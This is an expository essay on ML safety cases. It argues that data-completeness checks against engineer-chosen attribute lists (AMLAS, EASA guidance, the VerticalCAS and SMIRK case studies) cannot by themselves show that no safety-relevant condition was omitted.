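# Are dataset completeness claims circular when engineers choose the attribute list?

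## Training data, attribute lists and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases, and developers who put machine learning into cars and aircraft now write them too. Many of these newer safety cases include the claim that the training and test data are complete. To check this, engineers list the conditions they expect to matter, such as rain, darkness or a half-hidden object, and confirm that the data contain examples of each. There is dispute over how much this check can establish when the engineers wrote the list themselves.

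A safety case starts with one main claim, for instance that a car's vision system detects stop signs reliably enough. Its writers break that claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. They must also state their assumptions and the setting in which the system will be used. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only in that setting and under those assumptions. For example, a sound case for a vehicle on dry roads gives little assurance that it is safe on ice.

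With ordinary software, much of the evidence comes from comparing the program with its specification. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a stop sign in a camera image, which to a computer is an array of some six million numbers. Developers instead collect images, label them and fit a model to them, so the images serve as the specification. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, describe data as an encoding of the requirements that the model should embody. A missing kind of image is therefore like a missing line in a specification, but is harder to spot because nothing in a folder of images marks where it should have been. Gaps in test data matter too, because a reviewer learns very little about night driving from a 99% score on daytime images.

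The "stated environment" of an automated vehicle or aircraft is usually an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developers intend the system to work, such as road types, weather and time of day. A shuttle bus's ODD might be mapped city streets, in daylight, at low speed, with no snow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the machine-learning component inside it. The component's ODD can add parameters that mean little for the aircraft as a whole, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. It can also be narrower, excluding weather in which the model does not meet its requirements.

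### From a hazard to a data requirement

AMLAS, the University of York's method for building these arguments, derives data requirements from road hazards. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divided the work into six stages, from defining the scope of the argument to deploying the model. The second and third stages, which cover safety requirements and data, produce a completeness claim. Paterson and colleagues illustrate these two stages with a stop sign detector.

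The hazard is that the car misses the stop sign, enters a junction at speed and hits something. Analysts first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then need to know how many stop signs a car meets in that distance, how many camera frames show each sign, and how far the car travels while braking on a bad surface. They use these figures to set a safety requirement for the detector, which must find any stop sign on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements are that false detections, which can cause rear-end collisions, stay below 1% per frame and that the detector locate the sign to within 1.2 metres.

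None of that is stated in machine learning terms, so the next step is to translate it into quantities that developers can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues combine the three requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which reflects missed signs, false alarms and misplaced boxes, and they require at least 0.90. They also require the score to stay at that level as conditions vary.

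The attribute list enters the safety case at this point, because somebody has to specify which conditions are meant. An attribute is a named property that engineers use to describe a sample or a situation. AMLAS uses the term "dimensions of variation". The list for the stop-sign detector has six attributes. Rain and fog each range from none to high. Glare is either absent or comes from one of three angles, and ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The last two are how much of the sign is obscured (nothing, 10% or 50%) and how badly it is damaged.

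The choice of these six is based on an analysis of the operating domain and on knowledge of what makes detection difficult, and domain experts help set the limits. The list then largely determines the data requirement, which is that developers must obtain samples for each viable combination of the listed values. When the developers in the example examine their images, they find too few with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The check works as intended here, and it can reveal the shortage because heavy rain is on the list.

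AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate and balanced as well as complete. Relevant data match the place where the system will operate. The images in the example come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove from the data any signs that British roads do not have. Accuracy concerns errors in measurement and labelling. A box around a stop sign, for example, must enclose the whole sign even where something hides part of it. Balance concerns how many samples each class or group has. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

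For the fourth property, completeness, developers must specify how far the data have to be "complete with respect to a set of measurable dimensions of the operating domain". A data set can be balanced without being complete. For example, one with equal numbers of every road sign, all photographed at noon, is perfectly balanced between signs but covers almost none of the range of light levels.

AMLAS has changed a little since 2021. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool User Guide* (2022) follows version 1.1 of the guidance, but the fullest recent statement is the 2025 article by Paterson and colleagues, which differs from the first version in three ways that bear on completeness. First, the 2021 text let developers take their dimensions from either the safety requirements or the description of the operating context, whereas the 2025 article ties completeness to the robustness requirements,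 and so to the list they contain. Second, the 2025 article no longer requires verification data, which the model's developers never see, to be complete or balanced. Testers should fill that set with hard but realistic cases. In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues also wanted verification data to concentrate on difficult conditions, but they wanted all three data sets (development, internal test and verification) checked for completeness. Third, Paterson and colleagues concede that engineers can derive appropriate behaviour only from a complete description of the ODD, and they say that how to assure its completeness is still being researched.

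### Complete with respect to what?

The balance requirement in the stop-sign example calls for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, a list that an outside authority has published and anyone can count. No comparable publication lists the conditions in which a camera may have to see a sign. Roads are open environments, where sun, dirt, foliage, advertising and the camera's own faults combine in ways that nobody has enumerated, and new combinations turn up after data collection has ended. Paterson and colleagues accept that a complete set of possible inputs cannot be obtained for this kind of vision system. EASA similarly concedes that it is impossible to codify every background an image might have.

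A developer can check the claim that the data set contains enough samples of every viable combination of values on list A. A passenger would care whether it contains enough samples of every condition in the ODD that affects safety. Inferring this second claim from the first requires the extra premise that A leaves out no condition that affects safety. Counting samples cannot reveal an unlisted factor, meaning a safety-relevant condition that A omits, because the count covers only what A contains. Someone also has to judge which combinations are viable, meaning that they can occur.

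York's own examples show how easily attribute lists diverge. The 2021 guidance and the 2025 article have the same six authors, and both use road sign recognition as an illustration. The earlier list consists of time of day, weather and occlusion, with light and heavy snow among the weather values. The later list omits snow but adds glare and damage to the sign. Both include rain and fog, but the 2021 list gives each image a single weather value, so nobody would look for images with both. The 2025 list treats rain and fog as separate attributes and would require that combination. These are teaching examples and shouldn't be judged as finished engineering, but a data set could be complete on either list and have large gaps on the other.

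AMLAS includes the missing premise in its argument about data, which has two branches. In the first, developers claim that the data meet the data requirements, and a completeness check is evidence for that. In the second, they claim that the data requirements are themselves sufficient, and they must justify this in writing, possibly with expert review and statistical analysis. Paterson and colleagues also expect a justification for the choice of features. The case for the attribute list therefore depends on the second branch, which the completeness check does not support. The argument for the component also assumes that the wider safety process identified the right safety requirements. Critics call the argument circular because, they say, the knowledge behind the list also guided the collection of the data.

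The qualifier about measurable dimensions is also easily dropped. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, describes completeness simply as the data's coverage of the operating domain. Someone who read only that description could reasonably infer the stronger claim.

### Who asks for completeness

EASA comes closest to keeping the two claims separate. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) calls for a review of the data sets' completeness against the requirements and the defined ODD. Objective DM-08 adds a late verification step, in which the applicant should "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets". EASA expects applicants to meet this objective by reassessing the ODD and verifying "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". Under another objective,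 subject-matter experts review whether the ODD's parameters, and their ranges and interdependencies, are correct and complete.

So EASA does ask about the list as well as the data, but its methods for checking the list are less developed. The parameters should come from industry standards, and the reviewing experts should know how the system is integrated and how the component is developed, so they may well be colleagues of the people who wrote the list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly criticizes EASA for setting high-level objectives with only limited guidance on how to carry operational assumptions over into learning assurance. EASA's approach is also in some tension with York's, because EASA wants the test data to cover the whole ODD, whereas Paterson and colleagues allow verification data to cluster around the hard cases.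 A developer who has to satisfy both will probably need a systematic test set and an adversarial one.

The concept paper is guidance, not law, and EASA is still revising it. In November 2025 the agency published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. Issue 03 covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals.

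The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It includes completeness among the dataset properties that affect safety. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) before a full international standard, and following one is voluntary.

Article 10 of the European Union's binding AI Act requires the data sets used to develop high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and "complete in view of the intended purpose". This standard is also relative, but to a purpose, and the article leaves open who turns that purpose into a list of conditions. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products that other EU safety laws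 already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

For cars and aircraft, how the requirements apply matters more than when, because Article 10 does not bind manufacturers directly. Instead, the Act amends each sector's laws so that rule-makers must take the Act's requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response for aviation.

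Suppose a developer does everything these texts ask, so that the data contain samples for every viable combination of the listed attributes and the experts have approved the list. What does the complete score show about safety?

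## How a list of attributes becomes a coverage figure

To calculate a coverage figure, engineers list the combinations of conditions they require, then divide the number that appear in the data by the total number on the list. Software can do the counting in seconds. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the combinations, so what a score of 100% shows depends on how the engineers chose them.

### From attributes to a percentage

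In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They pick time of day, weather and occlusion as attributes that could make a sign harder to read. This choice has wider consequences than any other judgement in the process, because none of the later steps adds an overlooked attribute.

Next, engineers divide each attribute into values. Time of day gets seven, from early morning to night. Weather also gets seven: clear, and light or heavy rain, fog or snow. Occlusion is continuous, so Hawkins and colleagues divide it into eight levels from 0% to 70%. They want a written argument for such choices, including why steps of ten points are fine enough and why the data need no sign that is 80% hidden. Named values, such as times of day, need an argument too. Six in the evening is bright in June and dark in December across much of Europe, so two images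 with the same value can differ in brightness, which matters to a camera. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests translating times of day into ranges of illuminance, the amount of light that falls on a surface.

With sign class as a fourth attribute, the engineers then multiply the number of values for each attribute to get 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, or cells. Multiplying assumes that conditions matter in combination. If each condition mattered only on its own, the engineers would need to cover just 65 values (43 + 7 + 7 + 8), and 43 well-chosen images could cover them all.

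Some cells may not need any data. Engineers remove combinations that cannot occur and, often, combinations that can occur but do no harm. To do this, they must already know which combinations are possible and which are dangerous. Stefani and colleagues let engineers remove cells that exact physical relations rule out. If engineers have only a statistical estimate that a combination is improbable, the certification authority would have to accept its removal. Hawkins and colleagues remove nothing in the road-sign example, so all 16,856 cells remain.

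Each sample now goes into the cell that matches its labels. Engineers also choose a number n, the fewest samples that make a cell count as covered. Then:

coverage = (required cells with at least n samples) ÷ (all required cells)

In symbols, let B₁, …, Bₖ be the sets of values for k attributes, so that B₁ × … × Bₖ is the full set of cells. If R is the set of cells that remain after some are struck out, and N(b) is the number of samples in cell b, coverage is |{b ∈ R : N(b) ≥ n}| / |R|. Stefani and colleagues set n at 1 and accept only a coverage of exactly 1. One image per cell is weak evidence, since two photographs of a half-hidden sign at night in heavy rain can still differ in which half is hidden. But if n were 10, the road-sign system would need at least 168,560 images.

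This leaves a list of gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a data set with no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developers can photograph one, create a synthetic image, or explain why they don't need it. Hawkins and colleagues think completeness is impossible for most practical systems, so they expect developers to show which areas are incomplete and why this does not undermine the safety case. A real safety case may therefore depend less on the percentage than on the reasons given for the missing part, which are also matters of judgement.

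Lists of gaps can get very long. Suppose a data set has plenty of night images and plenty of heavy snow, but never both together. Across 43 signs and 8 levels of occlusion, that omission leaves 344 empty cells. A method by Asudeh and colleagues would report them as a single pattern: any sign, at night, in heavy snow, with any occlusion. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, describes the method as a search for patterns that have too few samples although every more general pattern (here, all night images and all heavy-snow images) has enough. The method suits tables with a modest number of categories and seems impractical for raw images or text unless someone has first described them by attributes.

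### How quickly the cells multiply

Hawkins and colleagues warn that the space to check grows combinatorially with the number of attributes and how finely their values are divided. Adding glare, which has four values on the later stop-sign list, to the road-sign example would increase the number of cells from 16,856 to 67,424. A data set with exactly one image in every original cell would drop from 100% coverage to 25%, with no change to the images or the model, because each image can fill only one of the four cells that replace its original cell.

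Engineers usually limit this growth with combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing. They require every combination of values for any two attributes, or any three, rather than for all attributes at once. For pairs, the data must contain each sign in each kind of weather, each kind of weather at each time of day, and so on, but it need not contain every combination of sign, weather, time of day and occlusion.

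The original road-sign list has 1,107 such pairs of values and 7,315 triples. Adding glare raises these to 1,367 and 11,743, so the number of pairs grows by less than a quarter while the number of full cells quadruples. Covering all the pairs takes fewer images than there are pairs, because each image contains one pair of values for every combination of two attributes. If every combination is obtainable, 344 well-chosen images are enough, and 344 are still enough after glare is added. Those images would cover about 2% of the original cells.

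Engineers who check only pairs of conditions assume that failures rarely need more than two at once. That is reasonable for a lot of software, but Hawkins and colleagues describe a situation where that assumption could be wrong. A car has its high beam on in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road, and another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. A data set could contain every pair and every triple of these five conditions without containing the whole scene. Hawkins and colleagues give this example because attributes are not independent, so data from normal driving will seldom include such a combination.

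Combinatorial coverage therefore makes a long attribute list practical. Without it, the extra work of adding an attribute gives engineers a strong incentive to leave it off, but even with it, the pairs and triples still come from the list they chose.

### Fifty-five million cells, or seventy-six thousand

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied the procedure to VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. They wanted to give applicants a repeatable way to meet EASA's demand that test data cover the whole ODD.

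Five variables describe an encounter: the other aircraft's relative altitude (up to 1,500 feet either way), the vertical rates of the pilot's own aircraft and the other aircraft (both up to 3,200 feet per minute, climbing or descending), the time left until the two are closest (up to 60 seconds), and the advisory the system gave a moment earlier. The researchers divided these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 values respectively, so an altitude bin is 30 feet deep and a time bin lasts one second. Multiplying the five counts gives 55,296,000 cells.

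The researchers then reduced two of the variables to a single value each. They dropped the previous advisory because it stops the system's advice from flipping back and forth and does not describe where the aircraft are. They dropped the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flew level in all the scenarios they considered. This left 192,000 cells.

Two constraints from the physics of flight came next. A collision requires the aircraft to close the vertical gap between them in the time that remains. If the intruder flies level, the gap can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and the researchers count anything within 100 feet as a near collision. The largest altitude difference that still matters is therefore

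h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × τ)

where h_max is in feet and τ is the remaining time in minutes. With six seconds left, the limit is 420 feet, and the researchers strike out everything above it. From about 26 seconds upwards the formula excludes nothing, because the whole altitude range is within reach. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart, with the pilot below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. Together the constraints cut the cells by 60.2%, to 76,416.

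The researchers used 1.97 million rows from their own earlier work, which they had not designed with coverage in mind. The rows filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. That is roughly 300 rows per occupied cell, so the earlier scenarios had repeatedly covered the same small region. After the constraints, the data filled 2,001 of 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. The score fell because the constraints had removed more than two thirds of the occupied cells. The researchers still had less work left, because the number of missing cells fell from 185,545 to 74,415. Stefani and colleagues reasonably treat this as the useful result, because their script lists the missing cells and engineers can turn each one into a new scenario to simulate.

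They also say that the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. For the two constraints, this is a fair claim as long as the intruder flies level. But most of the reduction came earlier, when collapsing two variables removed 99.7% of the cells. They collapsed the intruder's vertical rate because of a feature of the scenarios, not a law of physics. A climbing or descending intruder is within the ODD as the researchers define it, and its vertical rate affects whether the two aircraft collide.

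Putting that variable back multiplies the 192,000 cells by its 32 bins, for a total of 6,144,000. The intruder always flew level, so the existing rows all belong in one of those bins and still fill 6,455 cells.

| Attribute list for VerticalCAS | Required cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous advisory and intruder's vertical rate collapsed | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
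| The same, after the two constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |
| Previous advisory collapsed, intruder's vertical rate restored, no constraints | 6,144,000 | 6,455 | 0.105% |

Stefani and colleagues report the figures in the upper two rows, and the bottom row follows from them. Coverage of the same 1.97 million rows is 3.36% or about 0.1%, depending on whether one variable is on the list. If the previous advisory were also put back on the list, coverage would be between 0.01% and 0.1%, depending on how many different advisories the rows contain.

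The constraints would have to change too. Two aircraft that both move vertically can close at 6,400 feet per minute, so the altitude limit would stop excluding anything after about 13 seconds instead of 26. Stefani and colleagues point out that the formula needs this adjustment. The rule about aircraft moving apart would also need adjusting, because a pilot who descends below an intruder is still in danger if the intruder descends faster. Some cells were harmless only because an earlier step had fixed the intruder's path.

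Conversely, coarser bins can raise the coverage score. If engineers merge neighbouring bins into equal groups, count a cell as covered once it has one sample, and exclude no cells, coverage either rises or stays the same. In the extreme case, a list with the single cell "an encounter with another aircraft" reaches 100% with one row of data. Nobody would submit that list, but choosing 60-foot altitude bins over 30-foot ones is a small step in the same direction, and few reviewers would notice it in the final percentage.

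Stefani and colleagues acknowledge most of their method's limits. A covered cell shows that a test took place there, not that the system behaved correctly. They measure coverage over the inputs, but inputs that look alike to an engineer may be far apart inside the trained network, and inputs that look different may be close together. Treating all cells equally can direct effort to encounters that rarely happen. They used expert knowledge to judge how critical each variable is. For the demonstration, they assumed that this criticality was constant across the variable's range, although they say finer time bins would make sense where a pilot still has time to react. They call the study a proof of concept. The method also requires values with a natural order, so an attribute like the 43 sign classes would need separate treatment.

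### What the data are compared with

The VerticalCAS figures compare data with a grid that engineers derived from the ODD. Other measures use a different reference, and some can expose omissions that a grid cannot.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) deals with driving scenarios, such as another car cutting in or the car ahead slowing down, instead of single images. The paper, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, separates two types of coverage. Type I concerns whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD, and Type II concerns whether they cover everything relevant in the recorded driving data.

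To measure coverage of the ODD, they attach tags to scenarios, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". They then look at every pairing of a tag with a scenario category, count the examples up to a maximum of n, and average the results:

coverage(n) = [sum over all pairings of min(n, number of examples)] ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

This formula gives partial credit, unlike the one for cells. If n is 100, a pairing with 12 examples earns 0.12 instead of nothing.

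The coverage metric was tested on the HighD data set, which consists of the paths of more than 100,000 cars and trucks that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. The test used ten scenario categories and 18 tags, which make 180 pairings. Coverage was 100% with n at 10. By the paper's own counts, it falls to about 97% with n at 100, mainly because some pairings with lane changes are rare, the rarest having only 12 examples.

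All 18 tags concern the type, position, speed and movement of surrounding vehicles, and none concerns weather or light. The score would still have been perfect if every recording had been made on a sunny day at noon, so it doesn't measure coverage of rain. De Gelder and colleagues say that tags should follow from the ODD description and that one could compute a separate score for environmental conditions. Their formula also never requires two tags to appear in the same scenario so, like pairwise testing, it can give a perfect score when some combinations are missing.

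Their measures of type II coverage are more relevant to the problem of missing attributes because they use a recording as the reference, not a list. One measure is the share of moments in the data that fall within at least one scenario, which was about 75% with the ten categories. In the other quarter of the time, either no surrounding vehicle was doing anything the categories describe or there was no other vehicle. When this score is low, engineers can go back to the recording to find what they failed to describe, whereas an empty cell in a grid only points to something they have already listed.

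Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raises the score from 75% to 100% without any new data. The ego vehicle is the one whose point of view the analysis takes. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories as crude as "driving on a motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also give 100%. A faulty detector that reports scenarios where there are none would do the same.

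They therefore also measure the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. This coverage is 100% for vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres. It falls when they look further ahead or into neighbouring lanes, and vehicles two lanes away never play a main part in any of the ten scenario categories. This is a finer check than counting moments, but it still cannot reveal that engineers forgot glare, because a recording of vehicle paths contains no information about glare.

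The MLEAP project compared a much wider range of methods. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work for EASA over two years, but their conclusions are not the agency's official position. They began with EASA's definitions. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD, and the data requirements specify what counts as sufficient. It is representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the inputs the system will receive.

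Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues acknowledge in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that the two properties can conflict. A model needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them properly, but those examples distort the distribution. EASA's contractors had this problem with recordings for a system that transcribes air traffic control speech. Women supplied about 25% of the samples but make up 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, so the contractors marked the data as unrepresentative. A surplus of a small group would not count against coverage. The contractors also tried to assess the 67 accents in the data, but had to give up because they could find no figures on the accents the system would encounter in service.

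Some methods in the MLEAP review don't involve the operating environment. One common measure of completeness is the share of records with no missing entries. It compares a table with its own columns, so a table without blanks scores 100% even if every row describes the same afternoon. Other methods use the trained model as the reference. Neuron coverage, for instance, is the share of a network's artificial neurons that a set of inputs activates. Low coverage can point to a weakness in the data or the model, but high coverage is harder to interpret. A network trained on data without snow may have no neurons that respond to snow, so inputs without snow could activate all of its neurons.

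Experts can also supply the reference themselves, but this went badly in one of the contractors' trials. They were assessing data for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, and divided the distance between two aircraft into four risk classes, with limits at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 feet. They acknowledged that the limits were arbitrary. They gave the data four out of four for having values in every class, but in their own table none of the 94 million entries fell between 1,001 and 2,000 feet, so the score should have been three out of four. About 95% of the entries were above 2,000 feet, in the class they had labelled safe.

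They concluded that the class limits were unsuitable but declined to redraw them to fit the data, reasoning that limits should come from expertise about the application. This was the right decision, because fitting the limits to the data would have improved the score and removed the only sign that something was wrong.

Galibert and colleagues describe every method they tested as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis. They recommend combining several, some before training and some after. They also identify a problem that better tools alone won't solve, which is that estimating completeness objectively requires knowing the exact extent of the phenomena the data should capture. According to the full report, the true distribution is usually unknown.

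Most of these measures use the ODD in place of that missing knowledge, so it matters how closely the ODD matches the conditions a system actually meets. De Gelder and colleagues call these conditions the target operational domain and leave how to measure the match to future research. In the VerticalCAS study, the ODD stops at a vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute. An aircraft that climbs faster has no cell, so filling all 55,296,000 cells would not show how often pilots encounter such an aircraft.

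## Why critics call the argument circular

The inference from a perfect coverage score to data that leave out nothing important has two premises:

1. The coverage premise: the data contain enough samples of every required combination of values on the attribute list.
2. The list premise: the attribute list contains every factor in the ODD that affects safety.

If both premises are true, the data contain enough samples of everything in the ODD that affects safety. For this to follow, the list premise has to include the claims that the attribute values are fine-grained enough and that engineers removed only harmless combinations. The argument is then valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

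The coverage score supports only the coverage premise. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses signs in front of red brick. None of its six attributes describes what is behind a sign, so the engineers would get the same score whether or not brick walls caused the detector to miss signs. The score therefore can't help them determine whether brick walls are a problem.

People patient enough to fill every cell may also have chosen the attributes carefully, so a perfect score might be weak evidence about the engineers, but not about the roads.

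The conclusion can also be true when the list premise is false. Footage from ordinary driving will include some brick walls even if the engineers left them off the list. So a critic who refutes the list premise shows that the argument fails, but not that the data are inadequate.

Much of the published work on completeness concerns the coverage premise. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines completeness as whether the data span the ODD combinatorially, and Stefani and colleagues' procedure starts from a predefined ODD. For a route planner's training data, *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes something like De Gelder's type I coverage, which also takes the domain as given.

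*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) goes further and describes mapping the ODD's required diversity as a step that produces "an exhaustive list of attributes". But mapping an ODD description onto attributes cannot add a condition that the description leaves out, so the procedure alone does not establish that the list is complete.

Critics who call the argument circular can mean three different things. They may mean that it assumes its conclusion. They may mean that it leads to a regress, because the premise about the attribute list needs its own completeness argument, which needs another, and so on. Or they may mean that it suffers from dependence, because whoever checks the data has the same blind spots as whoever collected them. Dependence is the most serious problem. Strict circularity, the first meaning, occurs only in special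 cases, one of which is in a published safety case.

### SMIRK's eight pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system. A radar finds an object ahead of the car, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether it is a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They deliberately kept the ODD very small: a single-lane country road between green fields, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

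The engineers chose which kinds of pedestrian the data should include by looking through the simulator's catalogue of objects. For a real road, they could have observed traffic or studied accident statistics. They concluded that the people in the ODD were the eight figures the simulator offered: a man and a woman each in casual, business casual and business clothes, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, and a male road worker. They then required the images to represent all types of pedestrian in the ODD, and produced those images by sending each figure through 616 scripted scenarios, for a total of 4,928.

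The completeness requirement was almost certain to be met, because the same catalogue supplied both the list of pedestrian types and the pedestrians in the images. Borg and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no girls and no female road workers. Both groups are therefore missing from the list and the images, but the data still count as complete with respect to the list.

### Strict circularity

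An argument is strictly circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, or if a premise has no support except the conclusion. The completeness argument doesn't usually have this fault. The premise that the list includes the right attributes could be true before a project has collected any images, and the premise that the dataset covers the list could be true even if the list is very bad, so neither premise contains the conclusion that the dataset is complete.

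A completeness claim becomes circular when engineers define the domain by what they have already covered. Yin (2026) makes this charge explicitly in *Grading the Graders*, but about software that checks language models' reasoning rather than about datasets. Suppose a program is meant to find every solution of an equation. Its makers can claim completeness for polynomial equations up to degree four with real coefficients, because anyone can tell whether an equation belongs to that class before running the program. If they claim it for whatever the program happens to solve, completeness holds only for "the cases we completely verified", which Yin calls circular.

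The equivalent for data would be to define the ODD as the range of conditions in the recordings. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, use the term "recorded ODD" for everything the sensors captured while recording a dataset. A developer who judged a dataset against its own recorded ODD would always find it complete. Kroth and colleagues avoid this by comparing the recorded ODD with a separate one, which they derive from the tasks trucks and trams perform in cities.

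SMIRK's requirement on pedestrian types comes very close to being circular. Most of its other completeness requirements do not, and the clearest sign is that the data fail to meet one of them. Borg and colleagues require images of pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, but in the scenarios they list, the pedestrian always moves, at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second. Their evidence for the range of paces is the variety of shapes among the boxes around the pedestrians, which suggests walking and running but can't show that anyone was stationary.

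This gap matters for safety because Borg and colleagues themselves say that some detection systems have trouble with a stationary pedestrian on the road. The gap seems to have done no harm in the simulator. Three of the 25 system tests with pedestrians used a stationary one, and SMIRK braked in time in all three.

Each data set, taken separately, also fails the requirement on pedestrian types. Borg and colleagues used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification, so that the detector would face unfamiliar people in each round of testing. This was a sensible way to test it, but it means that the development data contain no child and no road worker, and only the three sets combined contain all eight types.

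Even in SMIRK, the coverage premise could turn out to be false. The charge of strict circularity holds only for listed attributes that come from the same source as the data.

### An argument for the list, and then another

Some guidance on safety cases treats the list premise as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on how to argue that autonomous systems are safe. Writers of safety cases often replace the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, which is easier to test. The templates add a side claim that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, because otherwise the two claims are not equivalent. If the property is having adequate data and the requirements are an attribute list,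 the side claim is the list premise.

The AMLAS data argument has separate branches for the claim that the data satisfy the data requirements (G3.3) and the claim that those requirements are sufficient (G3.2). Because it includes the second claim, AMLAS as written is not circular. A developer who reports only coverage has left out G3.2, and a critic who calls AMLAS circular has probably seen G3.3 without G3.2.

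The problem is that G3.2 requires developers to show that the data requirements preserve the intent of the safety requirements, which are usually the source of the list of conditions. If the safety requirements never mention what is behind a stop sign, the data requirements can match them perfectly and still ignore brick walls. The safety requirements in turn depend on the hazard analysis.

In SMIRK, this chain ends after three steps, and the same group of project partners was responsible for each one. For G3.2, Borg and colleagues rely on a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which people first read a document alone and then meet to compare findings. The reviewers worked in automotive research and development and came from the organisations that wrote the paper. A second inspection, with reviewers from the same organisations, supports the safety requirements. The hazard analysis came out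 of a workshop to which all these organisations sent people.

An inspection by Borg and colleagues led to two of the four robustness requirements, that the detector should work whatever a pedestrian's size or appearance. They also invited the developers of AMLAS to give a workshop and published the whole safety case for others to examine. Still, the evidence for the attribute list is mostly that people who worked on the project agreed on it.

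*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) discusses models that represent the causes of a car's perception failures as a network of conditions that influence one another. It describes an expert's conclusion and a satisfactory benchmark result as the conventional test of whether such a model is complete. It then gives a hypothetical case in which both are wrong. Analysts add traffic density to the model, the experts approve and the results satisfy the benchmark, but the missed detections that seem to come from dense traffic may actually come from a third variable that nobody has included.

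Yin states the regress most openly and applies it to the framework that *Grading the Graders* proposes. A formal check can guarantee that a verdict is complete for a given property, but whether that is the right property is a further question one level up. Yin therefore wants auditors to grade the stated domain as well, from domains that developers merely declare, through documented and tested ones, to formally characterised ones.

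In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) are cautious about a list of their own, though they don't mention a regress. They name nine areas in which developers need confidence in their training data, including bias, sufficiency and consistency. They match these with seven properties that traditional aviation software standards expect of detailed requirements, and find at least one area for each property. They say this suggests that the nine areas are necessary, but does not make the list sufficient or complete. They also mention matters outside the list, such as where the data come from and who controls them.

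Developers also can't solve the problem by adding a second list to check the first. Safety performance indicators are measurements that a company monitors to learn whether its safety case still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) records the objection that, in an open and changing environment, no set of indicators can be good enough at detecting that the case has become invalid. The paper raises this as a challenge for a safety argument to answer. The objection is about indicators, not attributes, but it has the same form as the objection to attribute lists.

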